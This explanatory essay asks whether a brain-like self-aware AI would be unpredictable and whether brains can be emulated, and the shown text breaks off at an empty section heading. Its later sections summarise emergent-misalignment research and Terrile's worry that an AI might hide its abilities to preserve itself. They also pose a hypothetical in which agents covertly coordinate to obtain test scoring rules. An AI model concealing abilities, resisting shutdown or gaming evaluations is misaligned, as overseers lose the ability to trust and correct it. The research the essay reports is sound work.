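# Would a self-aware AI built like a human brain be unpredictable, and can a brain be emulated at all?

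## The two claims and the terms they use

Two claims often appear together when people compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the brain. The unpredictability claim is that an AI with a brain-like design might become self-aware, and that nobody could then predict its behaviour because its awareness would have emerged without anyone designing it. The emulation claim is that such a machine is unlikely to exist because neuroscientists know too little about the brain to reproduce one in a computer. Here, a system is "self-aware" if it has and uses information about itself, whether or not it also feels anything.

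In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) took up a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He reported that machines surprised him "with great frequency" because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought the objection rests on the false assumption that a person who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment. A machine can therefore follow fixed rules that its owner knows and still surprise the owner. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) revisits the question for present-day learning machines. The emulation debate took its modern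 form when Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for scanning a brain and running a faithful software model of it.

### The two arguments, step by step

The unpredictability claim rests on this argument:

1. A system with a human-like neural architecture could become self-aware.
2. That awareness would emerge from the system, and nobody would have designed it.
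3. Nobody can predict what emerges.
4. So nobody could predict the system's behaviour.

A property emerges, in the loose sense the argument needs, when many parts have it together but none has it alone, just as water is wet although a single water molecule is not. In *Rise of the Machines*, Terrile comes close to stating the whole argument. He assumes that self-awareness emerges in sufficiently complex cognitive architectures, and he considers both its arrival and the motives that would come with it uncertain. Looser forms of the idea are widespread. In Physics Today's *emergent consciousness decoded*, a fictional piece set in 2116, scientists raise neural networks that develop much as a baby's brain does, but they cannot predict the networks' behaviour in detail or specify what makes one become conscious.

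The argument is incomplete because it draws a conclusion about behaviour from the emergence of awareness without assuming that awareness would influence much of what the system does. It also doesn't separate predicting whether a system will become self-aware from predicting what it will do afterwards, though engineers might manage only one of these.

The emulation claim has a simpler structure:

1. To emulate a brain, people must know how it works.
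2. Neuroscience is incomplete.
3. Neuroscientists will not close the gap soon.
4. So the emulation of a brain is unlikely.

In this debate, an emulation is a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes, not just its outputs. Few people dispute that neuroscience is incomplete. A commentator in Psychiatric Times (2026) wrote that science still understands almost nothing about how electrical activity in the brain gives rise to thoughts, feelings and consciousness. Specialists describe a narrower gap. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say it is still an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

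The requirement to know how the brain works is more contentious, because "how it works" can refer to the parts or to the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that knowing the parts and their local rules would be enough. A critic's commentary, *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap* (2010), grants that they may be right but adds that researchers must first learn much more about the whole system to find out which low-level facts and rules matter. The conclusion also needs a time frame, because a gap that will not close soon makes emulation unlikely soon but does not show whether it is unlikely over the next century.

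Both arguments start from ignorance about the brain. In *Is A.I. more than the sum of its parts?*, a thread on the Physics Forums website, a user notes that neuroscience cannot explain where consciousness comes from and asks whether complex chatbots could develop behaviour that nobody could predict from their parts. The emulation claim starts from much the same fact but concludes that the machine will probably never be built.

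The philosopher Corry Shores raises versions of both ideas in *Misbehaving Machines* (2011). He accepts that minds emerge from the activity of neurons, and argues that random fluctuations in that activity could make a person and an emulation of that person "veer off wildly" from each other. He also raises the holist worry that if every part of the brain depends on what all the others are doing, programmers may have to understand the higher levels of organisation before they can program the lower ones. Even if randomness made a copy diverge from its original, an observer might still find both fairly easy to predict.

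### Neurons, spikes, synapses and connectomes

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's fast signals. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. When those signals together push the cell past a threshold, it fires, sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end, the spike triggers the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross a narrow gap to the next cell and make it more or less likely to fire. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

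A neuron either fires or does not, but the rate at which it fires can also carry information. Maggots, for example, have a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the further the body stretches. The brain also has neuromodulators, chemicals that spread more broadly than ordinary neurotransmitters and change how neurons respond over seconds or minutes. The same circuit can therefore behave differently at different times with no change in its wiring.

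A connectome maps that wiring, showing which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. Researchers can make one at the level of single synapses only from a dead brain. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices that are often just tens of nanometres thick, and image them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the images contain very little information about the molecules involved, such as which neurotransmitter a cell releases, which receptors sit at a synapse, or how the cell's ion channels (the pores that carry its electrical currents) are distributed. These details determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires, so a connectome alone leaves both largely unknown.

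Computational neuroscientists build mathematical or software models of neurons and circuits, and must choose how much of this detail to keep. The simplest common choice is a point neuron, which has no spatial shape and sums its inputs until the total reaches a threshold. A Hodgkin–Huxley model follows the opening and closing of ion channels, which requires more computation. Synapses can have fixed strengths or strengths that change with the history of spikes. Where recordings from a living animal exist, modellers adjust the unknown quantities until the model reproduces the recorded activity, then test it on recordings they held back. They can also connect the model to a simulated body and compare the body's movements with the animal's. Where no such recordings exist, many of those quantities remain guesses.

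### How an artificial network differs from a brain

Artificial neural networks descend from an early theory of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations. Their framework has worked very well as a basis for software, but the historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that it is "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems.

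An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w represent the strengths of synapses, and the constant b shifts the threshold. The network has no cells or chemicals, and most designs have no spikes. Quanta Magazine reports that a modern network needs five to eight layers of these units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, said nobody would know where to put neuromodulators in such a network.

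The two also learn differently. The psychologist Donald Hebb observed in 1949 that pathways in the brain strengthen with use and weaken without it. In its simplest mathematical form, Hebb's rule changes a connection in proportion to the activity x of the sending neuron times the activity y of the receiving one:

Δw = η · x · y

Here η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Everything the rule needs is present at the synapse itself. Most artificial networks learn instead by backpropagation. A program measures the error E in the network's final output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it:

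Δw = −η · ∂E/∂w

This rule uses information about the performance of the entire network, and its inventors did not take it directly from neuroscience.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large network that developers train to predict the next word of a text. As The Transmitter points out, engineers did not design these models to explain the brain, and the models reflect neither its anatomy nor its biological constraints. Most are transformers, a type of network that processes a stretch of text in parallel. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls transformers strikingly un-brain-like, since they lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is full of loops, and Antikythera's *Ourselves* likens it to a recurrent network, in which a neuron's output at one moment becomes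 an input at the next. Language models have a kind of loop too, because each word they produce becomes part of the text from which they predict the next, but it runs through the text and not from neuron to neuron. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, whereas a brain keeps changing as it works.

Artificial networks could still resemble the brain at other levels. A team led by Ev Fedorenko, who studies language and the brain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that artificial networks and the human brain process sentences in similar ways. But high scores on such comparisons can be misleading, according to The Transmitter, and a match in activity does not show that two systems have the same parts or learn by the same rule.

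### Three senses of "human-like"

People often use the emulation claim to dismiss the unpredictability claim. They reason that a self-aware machine would need a human-like architecture and that nobody can copy a human brain, so how such a machine would behave does not matter. This argument works only if "human-like" means "a copy of a human brain". Even then, it shows only that the machine is unlikely to exist, so someone can accept the argument and still believe that a self-aware copy would be unpredictable.

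An AI's wiring could resemble a brain's to varying degrees. At one extreme, a program would match one person's connectome cell by cell. Its makers would need that connectome and probably much of the molecular detail it omits, and the emulation claim applies directly to such a program. At the other extreme, engineers borrow a general principle. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in cats that the visual system passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex features, beginning with simple lines. The convolutional networks that identify objects in photographs are built around a simplified version of that scheme, and engineers didn't need a cat's connectome to build them.

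A second way an AI could resemble a brain is in its learning rules. A network could adjust its connections as a brain does and end up with wiring unlike any person's. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University is working on this approach. In preliminary work, the group found that artificial neurons learned better when they fired at different rates. It has since theorised that signals modelled on neuromodulators would help a network keep learning over time. Such projects require some knowledge of how neurons change, but not a scan of anyone's brain.

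Terrile separates copying the brain from finding a working architecture by evolutionary search, in which a program randomly varies many candidate designs and keeps the better ones over many generations. He expects copying at the level of synapses to take at least a decade or two. He thinks the search could succeed surprisingly soon, although he concedes that having to retrain every altered network on all the data is a serious bottleneck. A design found this way might also have little in common with a brain except that a blind process produced both, so the term "human-like" would barely apply.

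Drives give the word another sense. Hunger, fear and the avoidance of pain push an animal to act, and a machine could have counterparts to them whatever its wiring. Turing imagined a "child machine" that would learn from reward and punishment signals. It would become less likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a punishment and more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. He noted that these definitions do not presuppose that the machine has feelings. Terrile worries about a drive that no one would put in on purpose. He suggests that a self-aware AI that had absorbed human writing would learn from it that people might threaten a machine like itself, and could come to seek its own preservation and conceal its abilities. This human-like motive would come from text and would not require any neuroscience. Turing was less worried about his machines. He wrote that their teacher would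 often know very little about what went on inside them but could still predict their behavior to some extent.

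## What makes behaviour unpredictable, and whether emergence does

The teacher of Turing's child machine can predict some of its behaviour but not all of it, much as a dog's owner can't say which tree the dog will stop at but knows it will come running at the sound of the food tin. Whether a system is unpredictable depends on what someone wants to predict, who is predicting it, what information they have, and how far ahead they are looking, so calling a system unpredictable without specifying these is not very informative.

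*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) combines the four in a formula. It deals with some measurable result V of an AI system's work, such as whether an answer is correct or a journey ends safely, and not with every detail of what the system does. The forecaster may use any method from a family F_b, where b is a budget of data, computing power or input features. Each method takes the history H up to the present and gives a probability for every value that V might have at a chosen time in the future. The unpredictability Q is the average error of the best method in the family:

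Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ], where the minimum runs over every p̂ in F_b

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is the actual outcome, S is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets worse, and E is the average over cases. A forecaster with more computing power or a fuller record may get a lower Q for the same machine.

The paper's example is six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. The first car's performance depends on how winding the road is and the second's depends on the fog, so a forecaster who knows the relevant condition can predict fairly well how a trip will go. For the next two cars, the forecaster needs to know both conditions. Neither condition helps predict when the last two cars will fail. A passenger would have good reason to prefer the first car to the last, even though they perform equally well on average.

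Even the best forecasting method can leave some error. If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, and the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. This error comes from chance in the coin. If a system is deterministic, and the forecaster has its full history and unlimited computing power, the remaining error Q falls to zero. A program with no source of randomness is therefore unpredictable only because its forecasters lack some of its history or enough computing power.

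### Single moves, averages and final results

In chess, one player can be almost impossible to predict in one respect and easy in another. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the ratings of two leading chess programs on 19 April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. These are Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of d points gives the stronger player an expected share of the points equal to

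1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stockfish's 208-point rating lead means it should score about 77% of the available points in a long match. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can make that forecast without being able to predict any move either program will play. Magnus Carlsen, the human world number one, was rated 2839 in September 2025, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). Human ratings come from a different pool of games, so the formula can't be used to compare his rating with Stockfish's, but few people would expect him to win.

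*Belief in Intelligence*, from Read the Sequences, asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than some ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can only guess the move that looks best to him, so he would guess the same move for both men. His belief is about the outcome of the game, which he expects Kasparov to win. The essay compares this with being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict each turn but is quite sure they will reach the airport. To be sure of this, the passenger needs to know only that the friend wants to get there and is able to.

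Not knowing which move a player will make is therefore different from believing that it moves at random. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose an onlooker has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose and gives each a 5% chance, while a second player picks its moves at random with those same odds. He makes the same forecast for each player's next move, but he expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose quickly. He also suspects that Deep Blue has found something he missed when it makes an odd-looking move, but would take the same move by the random player for a blunder.

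Averages are also often easier to predict than single acts. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) used games from the website Lichess to train networks to predict human blunders, which it defined as moves that cut a player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, a network given only the board correctly predicted whether an individual player's next move would be a blunder 67.7% of the time. For positions that had come up more than ten times, a network of the same general type correctly predicted whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered 75.3% of the time. The two tests used different positions, so the comparison is rough, but the researchers' suggestion that grouping decisions reduces the noise is plausible.

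Knowing the result in advance is not always enough. The passenger who is sure of reaching the airport may still want to know whether the driver will run red lights. Predicting the result also requires knowing the driver's goal. In a game, the rules set the goal, but if a machine developed a wish to preserve itself and hid it, as Terrile fears, its makers would base their predictions on the wrong goal.

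### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a general argument that people cannot foresee the actions of a machine smarter than themselves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take towards its objectives, even if we know what the objectives are. His proof is by contradiction:

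1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But the superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The idea is older than the proof. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, explains it with chess. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. An experiment in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) gives this some support. Its models learned chess from Stockfish's choices. One model matched those choices 19 percentage points more often than a simpler model did, and its tournament rating was 653 Elo points higher.

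Whether predicting a decision requires equal intelligence depends largely on what the forecaster may use. Arbital says that the designer of a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With such aid, a person who has the program can run a second copy on the same position and read off the move, provided the program's settings leave nothing to chance. A reader's comment on the article points out that one could even do the calculation by hand, though it would take an extremely long time. Yampolskiy could reply that a person with a copy of the superintelligence is no longer just a person, but then his result covers only unaided people, and the engineers who will want forecasts of advanced AI will not work unaided.

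The chess research on human players suggests that skill at a task differs from skill at predicting the people who perform it. The third step also overlooks this difference, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity and so requires whoever predicts an agent's decisions to be its equal. The researchers wanted to predict which moves people of a given strength would play, and they first tried existing chess programs. The strongest version of Stockfish they tested picked the human's move at most 41% of the time. They then trained a network called Maia on 12 million human games at each of nine skill levels, and at its best it picked the right move more than half the time. When they let Maia search ahead, which is what makes chess programs strong, its predictions became 5 to 10 percentage points worse. Stockfish is by far the better player, but it predicts weaker players' moves poorly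 because it looks for the best move, which they often miss. A forecaster can learn to predict such players from a large record of past behaviour, without matching Stockfish's skill at chess.

A weaker player can also predict a stronger one some of the time. A version of Maia trained on the games of players rated 1100, well below the website's average, chose the same move as the strongest Stockfish in 42% of positions, and a version trained on players rated 1900 did so in 46%. Many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece, that a beginner can see as well as a champion. These figures don't contradict the proof, which excludes only prediction that is both precise and consistent. Yampolskiy himself says that people can still do better than chance. In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list the proof as less than rigorous because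 it rests on an unstated definition of "superhuman". They add that it does not exclude imperfect predictions that are precise enough for the purpose, but they leave open how much predictability would be enough.

The proof doesn't apply to the machine in the unpredictability claim. An AI with roughly the abilities of a person is not smarter than every person, so assuming that somebody can predict it leads to no contradiction. The proof also doesn't depend on self-awareness, a brain-like design, or emergence. If it works at all, it works for any system cleverer than its observers, including Stockfish. One could substitute Kasparov for the superintelligence and a club player for the person, and conclude that club players cannot foresee all of Kasparov's moves. Yampolskiy ends his paper by speculating that a drive towards ever greater intelligence might produce a "superconsciousness" and so make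 machines still harder to predict, but he does not derive this from the proof.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the predicted. His own survey of the literature contains a counterexample to any strict version of this rule. An AI that is less capable than people overall may still surprise them if it searches possibilities they find hard to explore. Conversely, superhuman play is impossible in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, because people already know the best moves, so even a very clever opponent cannot surprise them with a better one.

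The argument survives only as a warning about how a machine will reach its goal. Yampolskiy observes that there are many ways to reach any desirable state of the world and that most of them have bad side effects. A designer who knows only a machine's goal and its competence can't be sure which way it will choose. This is a good reason to test a powerful system and limit what it can do, but it doesn't show that the system's behaviour is entirely unpredictable. Yampolskiy agrees that people can make some useful predictions about the AIs they design.

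### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

People who claim that a self-aware AI would be unpredictable usually rely less on its superior intelligence than on emergence, so they must assume that nobody can predict what emerges. Whether that is true depends on which kind of emergence they mean. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern that level. The philosopher Mark Bedau, who developed the idea of weak emergence to describe what complexity scientists study, instead calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the parts but people can derive it only by simulating the system step by step.

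Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates weak emergence with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

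Three live cells in a horizontal row on an otherwise empty grid become a column at the next step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the end cells have only one each and die. The dead cells just above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come to life. The same rules then turn the column back into a row, and the pattern alternates forever. None of the rules mentions alternation, but anyone can work out with a pencil that this pattern alternates.

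Two patterns of five live cells show how much the work needed to predict a pattern can vary. The glider reappears in its original shape every four steps, shifted by one cell along the diagonal, so we can calculate without a simulation that it will be 1,000 cells away after 4,000 steps on an empty grid. The R-pentomino grows into a spreading tangle of cells that takes 1,103 steps to settle into a stable or regularly repeating form. There is no known formula for that number. People found it by running the pattern, which gives the same result every time.

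The R-pentomino seems to be an example of what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if finding its state after n steps takes about as much work as going through all n of them. By contrast, if a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over once a minute, we can tell without following each turn that it will show heads after a hundred minutes, because a hundred is even. Yampolskiy cites irreducibility in support of his thesis and describes it as the principle that people can't predict complex programs without running them.

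Running such systems is still a way to predict them. Someone who runs a copy of the R-pentomino on a fast computer will know how it ends long before a slower machine finishes. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, describe weak emergence, in Bedau's sense, as combining predictability with incompressibility, so a forecaster can get the answer only by working through the intermediate steps. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues more directly that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence, and that weakly emergent behaviour is unpredictable only in practice.

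To forecast a system in practice by running a copy, people need its rules, its exact starting state, every outside input it will receive, and a computer faster than the original. They have all of these for the Game of Life but none for a living brain, and if the brain's activity is chaotic, even a tiny error in the starting state would grow. An AI program lies in between, because its makers can copy it exactly but can't copy the people and other programs it will meet. The researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, whom Yampolskiy quotes, say that some behaviour of AI agents appears only through interaction with the world and with other agents. A system that learns of a prediction about itself might also act to defeat it.

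Predictability also depends on how far ahead one looks. People have built general-purpose computers inside the Game of Life, and it follows from Turing's work that no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever die out. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy also cites, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. These limits concern methods meant to work for all programs over unlimited time. They don't prevent anyone from finding out what a particular program will do in its next million steps, and they apply to spreadsheets and tax software as much as to artificial minds.

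Sometimes a forecaster can ignore most of the detail. A physicist, for example, can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Yampolskiy reports that Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found computationally irreducible systems that become predictable, and in some cases reducible, when described more coarsely. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) compared coarse and detailed models of the Game of Life. Simple models of the whole grid easily predicted its large-scale properties once fitted to simulation data, while a model built up from the rules for single cells failed badly.

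That result lends some support to both sides. It suggests that knowing the parts may be a poor guide to the whole, as believers in emergence have always said, but that people can still predict the whole, though only after watching it run. The first self-aware machine would have no predecessors of its own kind to watch, so its engineers would have to rely on smaller or simpler versions. Experiments on trained networks can help to show whether those versions are a good guide.

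Some philosophers doubt that weak emergence is a feature of the world, because a definition based on what people can derive seems to describe their knowledge instead. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports this objection and tries to give the idea a firmer basis. The objection hardly matters for the unpredictability claim, which is about what people can find out. Chalmers's version depends even more clearly on the observer, since a phenomenon can be unexpected at first and later become routine without any change in the system.

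### If awareness were strongly emergent

Strong emergence would be a more serious obstacle. Murialdo and colleagues report that Chalmers considers consciousness a clear case of it, while Bedau thinks that supposed cases of strong emergence are mysterious and hard to describe scientifically. If Chalmers is right about phenomenal consciousness, the fact that it feels like something to be a certain system, nobody could deduce from a machine's wiring whether it has experiences.

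Its behaviour might still be predictable. The movement of a robot's arm is a physical fact about motors and currents. If the laws for those parts settle how the arm moves, a forecaster with enough information and computing power could predict the movement without learning whether the robot felt anything. Emergence would make the behaviour unpredictable only if the emergent property also acted on the parts and made them depart from their own laws. This is a strong form of what philosophers call downward causation. In a digital computer it should be detectable, because the processor would sometimes give a result that its instructions don't allow. Engineers could look for such errors by running the same program, with the same inputs, on a second machine.

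Even an influence of that kind need not be erratic. The British emergentists, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s, believed in strong emergence, and their view allows emergent properties to follow regular laws that people must learn by observation. A cook who doesn't know why salt dissolves in water can still predict that it will. If a certain arrangement of circuits always produced a certain kind of awareness, and that awareness always had the same effect, the first case might surprise everyone, but people could learn to predict later ones.

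Schoeman (2024), in *Epistemic Opacity*, a master's thesis in philosophy, argues that people struggle to understand artificial neural networks in much the way they struggle to understand brains, because both process information in similar ways and their opacity is an emergent feature of such systems. The similarity is open to dispute, given how differently the two learn. But even if Schoeman is right, explaining a system and predicting it are separate tasks. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends building a second model solely to predict when the first will succeed or fail, without needing to explain how the first works. Maia similarly predicts human moves from past games, without a theory of how people think.

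### Surprises from trained networks

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One of their examples was arithmetic. Small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero, but the score jumped when the model reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

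Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose that a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability p, and that the marker gives credit only if all L symbols are right. If the errors are independent, the score is

score = p^L

If a model must get all ten symbols of an answer right, it scores about 0.1% when its chance of getting each symbol right is 50%, 11% when that chance is 80%, and 60% when it is 95%. The score seems to jump from near zero even though the underlying skill improves steadily. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match. They also produced artificial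 "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

Their explanation makes the jumps much less mysterious, but the jumps still matter. A computer program with one wrong symbol may not run, and its user needs the whole program to work. Whether researchers could have predicted the jump depends on whether they had measured p and knew how it was changing. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 in 2023. Using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, it accurately predicted GPT-4's final average error at guessing the next piece of text. In its report on GPT-4, the company also said that some specific abilities remained hard to predict.

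By 2025 the dispute had moved from whether jumps are real to how well performance on particular tasks can be forecast. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues gave one possible reason in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained the same small networks many times from different random starting points and found that, for some tasks, a network tended either to acquire the ability or to miss it almost completely. The chance of acquiring it rose smoothly as the networks got bigger. A laboratory that trains one very large model sees only one of the possible outcomes, which may look like a sudden breakthrough. A forecaster can therefore estimate the chance of success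 well and still predict an individual model's performance badly, as with blunders in chess.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, reports a more troubling surprise. A misaligned model is one that pursues or recommends things its makers would reject as harmful. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for computer code with code that had security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the researchers used the same faulty code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, the effect disappeared. The broader change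 in the model's behaviour therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the examples, and not just on the bad code.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before this result was published found it highly unexpected. Turner and colleagues produced the effect at will in several families of models, including a model with only half a billion parameters, by training them on other kinds of harmful data such as bad medical advice. Researchers at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), then found a pattern of internal activity, associated with toxic characters in the training text, that could help predict whether a model would turn out misaligned. "Emergent" here has Chalmers's weak sense of unexpected. It describes what experts knew early in 2025, and within months researchers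 had methods for producing and detecting the effect.

Still, the damage can come from the first occurrence, which may not happen in a controlled experiment. Consider a hypothetical test of many AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The testers intend to keep the agents apart, but the agents find a way to exchange messages and work together to obtain the scoring rules. An observer might have guessed that the agents would take an interest in the scoring. The coordination would be much harder to foresee from the behaviour of one agent alone, and the agents would not need to be self-aware or built like brains to do it.

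## Chaos in the brain and how far it reaches into behaviour

A copy of a living brain would start with small errors, and their effect would depend on whether they shrink or grow. In some systems errors shrink, as when two marbles that start at different points on the side of a bowl both come to rest at the bottom. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially, even though the system follows fixed rules that involve no chance. For example, two double pendulums (each made of one pendulum hanging from the end of another) that start in almost the same position can soon be swinging quite differently.

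The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such errors grow. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ apart, then after a time t their distance is on average about

distance = δ · e^(λt)

A positive λ means that the system is chaotic, and a negative one means that the copies converge. A forecast stops being useful when the distance reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon:

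T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast very little. Suppose a forecast of a circuit loses one bit of precision every 10 milliseconds, so the error doubles in that time and λ is about 69 per second. Measuring the starting state a million times more finely adds about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The forecast then lasts 20 × 10 milliseconds, or 0.2 seconds, longer, and a further millionfold improvement adds only another 0.2 seconds.

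The review *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives experimental doubling times for real nervous systems. In guinea pig cells from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, the uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of epileptic seizures it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the same millionfold improvement would extend predictions of seizure activity by 6 to 10 seconds.

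The formula gives the horizon only for a system's detailed state. A meteorologist who can't say whether it will rain in Berlin on a particular day next January can still say that January will be colder than July.

### One simulated circuit, resumed twice

Nobody can return a living brain to an earlier state to see whether it would do the same thing again, but researchers can do this with a simulation. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of a small piece of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, the region that processes touch, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Real synapses are unreliable. For one type of connection in living cortex, researchers estimate that a spike triggers the release of neurotransmitter only about 10% of the time. The model's synapses also fail at random and sometimes release neurotransmitter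 when no spike has arrived, and some of its ion channels open and close at random.

The researchers saved 40 complete states of the running model, resumed it twice from each with different random numbers, and compared the voltage of each neuron in the two runs. Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference was more than half of that between two unrelated runs. The two runs remained slightly more alike than unrelated runs for about 400 milliseconds. They diverged at almost the same speed when the researchers simulated seven such circuits side by side, with about 220,000 neurons in all.

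Different random numbers would make two runs of any noisy system differ, so this doesn't yet show that the circuit is chaotic. To test that, the team gave both runs the same random numbers and added a single spike to one neuron in one run. The runs still diverged, more slowly than before but eventually almost as far. Much the same eventually happened with a pulse of current so weak that most of the spikes it shifted moved by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

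To test the noise without the chaos, the team also ran the model with each neuron receiving a recording of its input spikes from an earlier run, so that no disturbance could spread from cell to cell. The voltages still differed between runs, but by less. In the full model, then, noise at the synapses starts the differences and the network amplifies them. This makes the circuit harder to predict than the horizon formula suggests, because even a perfect measurement at one moment would not reveal which synapses will fail during the next, and each failure is a new error for the network to amplify.

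Nolte and colleagues also found that sensory input can make some of the model's neurons fire reliably. Signals from the whiskers reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. When the team fed the model spikes that other researchers had recorded in the thalamus of rats during whisker movements, some neurons fired at the same moments in run after run, to within a millisecond, with all the noise still switched on. The signal was fairly weak because thalamic fibres supplied at most 7% of the connections onto neurons in the layers the team examined. Most of those neurons were much less reliable when the team replaced the circuit's own responses with a recording of its background activity. The connections that amplify noise therefore also spread the reliable response.

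The circuit remained chaotic during the stimulus. Two runs resumed from the same saved state diverged about as quickly as before, until they were only as similar as any two runs given that stimulus. Spike timing was also precise only briefly, and only a small group of neurons came close to perfect reliability. The model leaves out the effects of neuromodulators within the circuit and of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. It also has no body, so it can show how fast spikes diverge but not whether that divergence would change a rat's behaviour.

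### An extra spike in a living brain

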